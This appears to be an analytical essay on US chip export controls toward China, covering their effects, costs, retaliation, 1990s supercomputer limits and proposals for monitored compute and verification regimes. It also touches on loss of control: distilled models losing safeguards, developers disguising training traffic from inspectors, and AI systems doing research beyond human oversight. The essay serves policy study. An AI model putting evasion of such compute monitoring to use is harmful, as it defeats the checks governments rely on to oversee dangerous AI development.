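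China has had more trouble concentrating chips in one place than CSIS expected, which strengthens the case for the controls. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training sites and keep pace as they grew, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. China may have larger secret sites, and CSIS suggests they could be disguised as aluminium smelters, which also use a lot of electricity.

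The stable gap between models is evidence against them. One reason it might stay stable is that, in the earlier formula, a follower's delay grows only with the logarithm of its disadvantage in computing power, and shrinks when efficiency improves faster. With a sevenfold disadvantage, a delay of seven months implies that efficiency improves about 28-fold a year, which is within the range of published estimates. At that rate, doubling the disadvantage to fourteenfold would add only about two and a half months. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it compares whole countries instead of individual developers and ignores distillation. But it shows how the gap in chips could widen a lot while the gap in models widened slowly. Supporters who expect China to suddenly fall much further behind need another reason, such as that automated research will require enormous numbers of chips and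 will then speed up everything else.

### Do controls defeat themselves?

Chatham House argues that the controls leak, that better algorithms increasingly make up for missing hardware, and that the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it as well as on who has the best model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors.

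The controls certainly have gaps, but even with smuggled and rented chips China remains far behind in computing power, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit how much Chinese companies have. The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because American developers can also use efficient methods, including those that DeepSeek publishes, and can apply them to many more chips. The point about wider use is good, because many companies will do well with a cheap model that is six months old. That is a reason to expect less economic benefit from the controls, but it doesn't show that they have had no effect on the frontier.

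The argument that controls push China to replace American chips with its own is the hardest to settle. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) suggests that a complete cutoff could speed up the development of Chinese chips, whereas capped sales of slower American chips could keep China a follower. Licensed sales of the H200 rest on roughly this reasoning, which assumes that Chinese companies will buy American chips when they can. They often would, but Beijing discouraged them from buying the H20 when Washington allowed it, which suggests that the Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whatever the United States sells.

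The controls have probably given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. They have also denied it the best machines, factories and memory, and its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The controls have probably increased China's effort to make chips but made that effort less productive. American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it.

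### What the controls cost

Nvidia has lost the most sales. In May 2025 it took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20 chips it could no longer sell to China and told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the next quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so the lost sales were about 15 per cent of what it might have taken in. This probably overstates the lasting cost. When memory and packaging are scarce, Nvidia can use them to make chips for other customers, although it could not reuse what had already gone into finished H20s. The larger risk for American companies is that Chinese programmers get used to Huawei's software and do not switch back.

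The controls also create problems for other countries. Chatham House argues that Washington's changes of policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, and encourage middle powers to depend less on American technology. Fudan University describes a draft American rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have tied very large chip exports to security assurances from the host government and investment in the United States. Fudan argues that inspections on that model would turn foreign data centres into American "enclaves". A Chinese university may be inclined to stress such friction, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also worried that Washington would use the export licences as leverage over allies.

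The November rule has had more tangible effects. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Yam News. Data centres in those countries lose Chinese customers because of an American policy that their governments did not choose.

### Retaliation

China's strongest response has been to restrict minerals. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need licences for many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. After Trump met Xi that month, Beijing suspended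 those rules for a year and Washington suspended an extension of its own export blacklist. The dispute was also about tariffs, so chip controls were not its only cause, but it showed that Beijing could make Washington suspend an export control.

The draft rules of October 2026 are a milder measure. They would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. It would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through websites or apps, and it would exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip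 on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country. It would be an odd form of retaliation, since American developers do not depend on Chinese models. The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, a goal close to one of the US government's reasons for restricting chips.

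### Would a slower China mean less misuse?

Much of the misuse that worries Washington can be done with models behind the frontier. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the People's Liberation Army, who loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu into what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot had secretly passed the request to Claude. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek, which also secretly passed their requests to Claude. These users had chosen Chinese models that were already good enough for their purposes, so denying them the next model would not have stopped the surveillance.

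Slowing China also does nothing to reduce misuse by the countries that control the chips, or by their partners. The United States used AI to help choose targets in Iran, and Emirati officials used it to run fake influencers. A larger American lead would give such governments more power relative to everyone else. Whether that reduces harm depends on how well courts, legislatures and voters restrain them, which chip controls do not affect.

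The controls may make some models less safe by giving Chinese developers another reason to distil. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. The controls are probably a minor cause, though, because distilling is cheap and developers would want to do it even if they had plenty of chips.

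The clearest benefit of chip controls is indirect. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so slowing those companies also delays attackers' access to the models. If the controls delay Kimi K4 by six months, defenders get up to six more months to repair software before attackers can download it, although American open-weight models would limit the gain. The Chinese government could lengthen the delay. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

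A lead could also let American companies slow down to work on safety without China overtaking them. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that this depends on how the slowdown would change the gap. If Chinese progress relies heavily on distilling American models, Chinese developers would slow down too. If that progress is mostly homegrown, a seven-month lead would allow a pause of about seven months at most.

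## How long can control over chips last, and could countries share it?

The United States has tried to limit other countries' computing power before. For most of the Cold War it controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main manufacturer, to jointly control sales of the fastest ones. American officials feared that hostile governments would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and find submarines. These controls worked well at first, but in the 1990s computers improved so fast that the United States had to keep raising the speed above which they applied.

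### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

From 1991 the limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance (TPP) today, MTOPS took account of the length of the numbers a computer worked with. It measured the hardware's theoretical speed rather than its speed on any particular program.

The figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The first two are the official definition of a supercomputer. The others are the levels above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

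| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999–2000 | 12,300, then 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The last increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular 32-processor server would reach 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the 1994 definition of a supercomputer.

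Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a cluster. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found that clusters of ordinary workstations did well on problems that split into independent parts but badly on problems such as weather prediction, because the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Even so, countries without advanced chip factories could build more powerful computers by linking cheap processors. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which its engineers built from commercially available chips after US conditions had kept most scientists from using an imported Cray supercomputer.

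Three American reviews in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping MTOPS, partly because the speed of one machine meant little when a buyer could connect many. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls, approved a new metric.

### When can a government control a computer?

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments cannot practically control. The ceiling is the least computing power needed for the military tasks they want to prevent. In mid-1995 the researchers put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and an important group of military tasks began at about 7,000. They expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Meanwhile, better software would reduce the computing power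 each task needed.

They named six things that make a computer hard to control: small size, an active second-hand market, easy upgrades, large numbers in use, sales through dealers, and a low entry price. They judged that a popular system became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US government's auditors, objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this judgement. It also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. Washington may therefore have given up some control before it had to, under pressure from an industry that wanted to sell more. Enforcement also had problems. Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was being used for.

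The same six factors lead to opposite conclusions for a single AI server and for a site that trains frontier models. The example training site below is xAI's Colossus as of March 2025, as described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

| Factor | Server with eight AI chips | Site for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a van | 200,000 chips drawing 300 megawatts |
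| Second-hand market | Owners can resell it | Owners need new chips every few years to keep up |
| Upgrades | Owners can link it to other servers | Owners need more power and cooling |
| Number | Nvidia alone sells millions of chips a year | About 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023 |
| Sales | Often through several companies | Mostly to a few very large buyers |
| Price | About $240,000, at $30,000 a chip | $7 billion |

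Another difference from the 1990s is that the computing power needed to train a frontier model keeps rising, so a limit on large sites can stay useful longer than a limit on supercomputers did. But the computation needed for any particular dangerous ability falls over time, as it did for weapons design. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, about a sixth of the rating of a slow new desktop in 2004. Chip limits will probably be better at delaying the next frontier model than at keeping people from getting the abilities of an old one.

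### Which losses of control could governments reverse?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how governments could lose the ability to halt or slow frontier AI. MIRI is a Californian group that favours an international halt, but governments with milder aims would need much of the same monitoring. The plan in Barnett's paper would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the ban.

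The table gives five of the 15 ways in which Barnett thinks this plan could become unworkable.

| Development | How hard to reverse, according to Barnett | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips already sold | Difficult | Yes, through smuggling and legal sales |
| Chipmaking spreads to many more suppliers | Difficult | Hardly, apart from China's own industry |
| Developers can train large models across many small sites | Difficult | Partly, since companies are publishing methods |
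| Training a model of a given ability takes less computation | Almost impossible | Yes, with estimates of 3 to 60 times less each year |
| Someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | No, since Barnett considers existing models less dangerous than that |

Most AI computing power is still in large data centres, but even a small untracked share could matter. One per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, if their owner could link them. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first, and might refuse to declare chips in military data centres. Stockpiling is plausible, since Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the American restrictions of December 2024.

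New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Barnett thinks it is unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Training spread across small sites would be harder to police. Governments could limit the memory or number of chips allowed in unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or use intelligence agencies. Lower limits would require more intrusive inspections, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

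How long chip limits could work depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model first takes 10^27 FLOP to train. If that requirement fell threefold each year, then after about four years the 760 H100s allowed by the November 2026 rule could train an equivalent model in a year of computing. A single H100 could do so after about ten years. If the requirement fell 60-fold each year, those four and ten years would shrink to about one and three.

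Governments would have to restrict research to slow this progress, and Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would probably require such restrictions. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. That would seriously intrude on scientific freedom, and the failed American attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s suggests that ideas are hard to contain. Watching human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems came to do the research themselves.

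Releasing a dangerous model would be even worse. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help somebody build one that could. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. After a release, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model, as well as the large ones that could train it.

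The losses that Barnett considers reversible are mostly political, since a government that refuses inspections today can allow them later. The hardest to reverse are mostly technical, and nobody knows how far they can go before control becomes impossible, so Barnett wants governments to act early. This is a good argument for steps that impose little burden, such as recording where chips are, but it is less persuasive for burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty could justify them at almost any time.

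### Chips in return for safeguards

Export controls mainly deny chips to rivals, but Belfield would also use access to chips as a reward. Under a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", member countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed agreed safeguards. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

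National regulators would check AI companies. Before a large training run, a company would have to assess the risks and show that it could protect the model's weights, and independent testers would examine the model before its release. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulator was doing its job, and might eventually inspect data centres. Exporters would keep a shared register of chips, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

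Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 5 per cent of a site's registered chips were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time. This works only if the owner cannot borrow chips from elsewhere before the inspectors arrive.

Importing countries would have a strong reason to join, because they need new chips every few years. Exporters would also gain, since a country with no safeguards could otherwise attract developers who wanted to avoid the rules. For the agreement to work, only a few exporters would need to join: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

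But some importers might resent having to ask permission. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips. China objects to the existing export controls, while the United States and its allies would worry that Chinese officials in a shared agency might spy on them. Belfield therefore thinks the agency is more likely to begin without China, the main target of today's controls.

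China might reconsider if joining gave it chips that it cannot otherwise buy. That offer is most valuable while Huawei makes so few chips, so the United States may have a stronger bargaining position now than it will in the 2030s. But the agreement would not prevent all misuse, because its safeguards mostly concern how companies train, protect and release models. A government could follow them all and still use AI to spy on its citizens.

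### Could rivals check each other?

Scher and Thiergart, also of MIRI, examine how the United States and China could verify an agreement to limit training. Foreign inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Interviews and whistleblower protections could help uncover secret projects.

A data centre would keep a record of every job to show what its chips had been doing. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs in a facility that both countries trusted, then check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million, so inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of the site's time to rule out such a run. They would have to account for about 68 per cent to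 rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Building a facility that both countries trusted would be difficult, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the more advanced methods to need years of research. But Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. Missiles are, however, easier to count than computations.

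*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop large training runs everywhere. Governments would set quotas for chip production and keep a global register of computing power. Some chips would have built-in limits on computation or need a renewable licence to keep working. Auditors would check supply chains and usage records, and authorities could seize illegal chips. An expert panel would revise the limit on training as efficiency improved.

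The proposal shares much of its technical basis with Scher and Thiergart's work, so the two are not independent evidence that verification would succeed. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments may not yet have the will to attempt it. The leading country would have to give up its advantage, and the others would have to give up their chance to catch up. They would probably agree only if they feared the next model more than cheating by a rival. Barnett would let everyone keep using existing models, so they would lose less from a halt, but this would do nothing about people who already misuse those models.

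### Who would have power over whom?

Whoever decides which countries get chips has power over their economies and armies, and may use that power for purposes unrelated to AI safety. CSIS (2025) argued that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States never enforced, made NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states feel slighted. CSIS also objected that controls once presented as narrow had become "a global regulatory ordinance".

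Chips that need a renewable licence to keep working would make this problem worse, because a government that issued the licences could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Concentrating chips in a few monitored sites to prevent misuse might also help a small group inside one country keep the most powerful AI for itself. Davidson and colleagues describe this as one route to a coup.

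Supporters of shared control reply that the United States already has this power and can change its export rules whenever it likes. An agreement could instead set published conditions and restore access to any country that met them. Belfield describes technology that would let a large training run begin only after several parties had approved it.

Shared rules would probably protect countries from the whims of one government, but not from a group of exporters acting together. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly object that it unfairly lets some countries have a dangerous capability and denies it to others. If training runs needed unanimous approval, any party could block the others' research. Unanimous approval for shutdowns would prevent one government from switching off a rival's chips, but it would also let a single ally protect a country that cheats. Requiring a large majority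 for either decision would be a reasonable compromise.

### Where diplomacy stands

Current negotiations are much less ambitious. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international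 agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

These measures do not limit access to chips, and human control alone would not prevent misuse. On the day of the announcement, Burnham also said there were signs that hackers had used AI to attack the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Those attackers may have had full control of their AI. Incident reporting could be more useful against misuse, because much of the evidence now comes from the few companies that choose to publish it.

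The G20 would also be an awkward place to negotiate limits on chips. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are members, but Taiwan is not, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union.

The United States and China have agreed on even less. The Shenzhen summit in November produced little on AI beyond the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, and it did not resolve the dispute over chips.

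Barnett suggests the two governments could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their models can do. If the first lists covered only sites that satellites can already see, neither government would reveal much, but each could check whether the other was honest.
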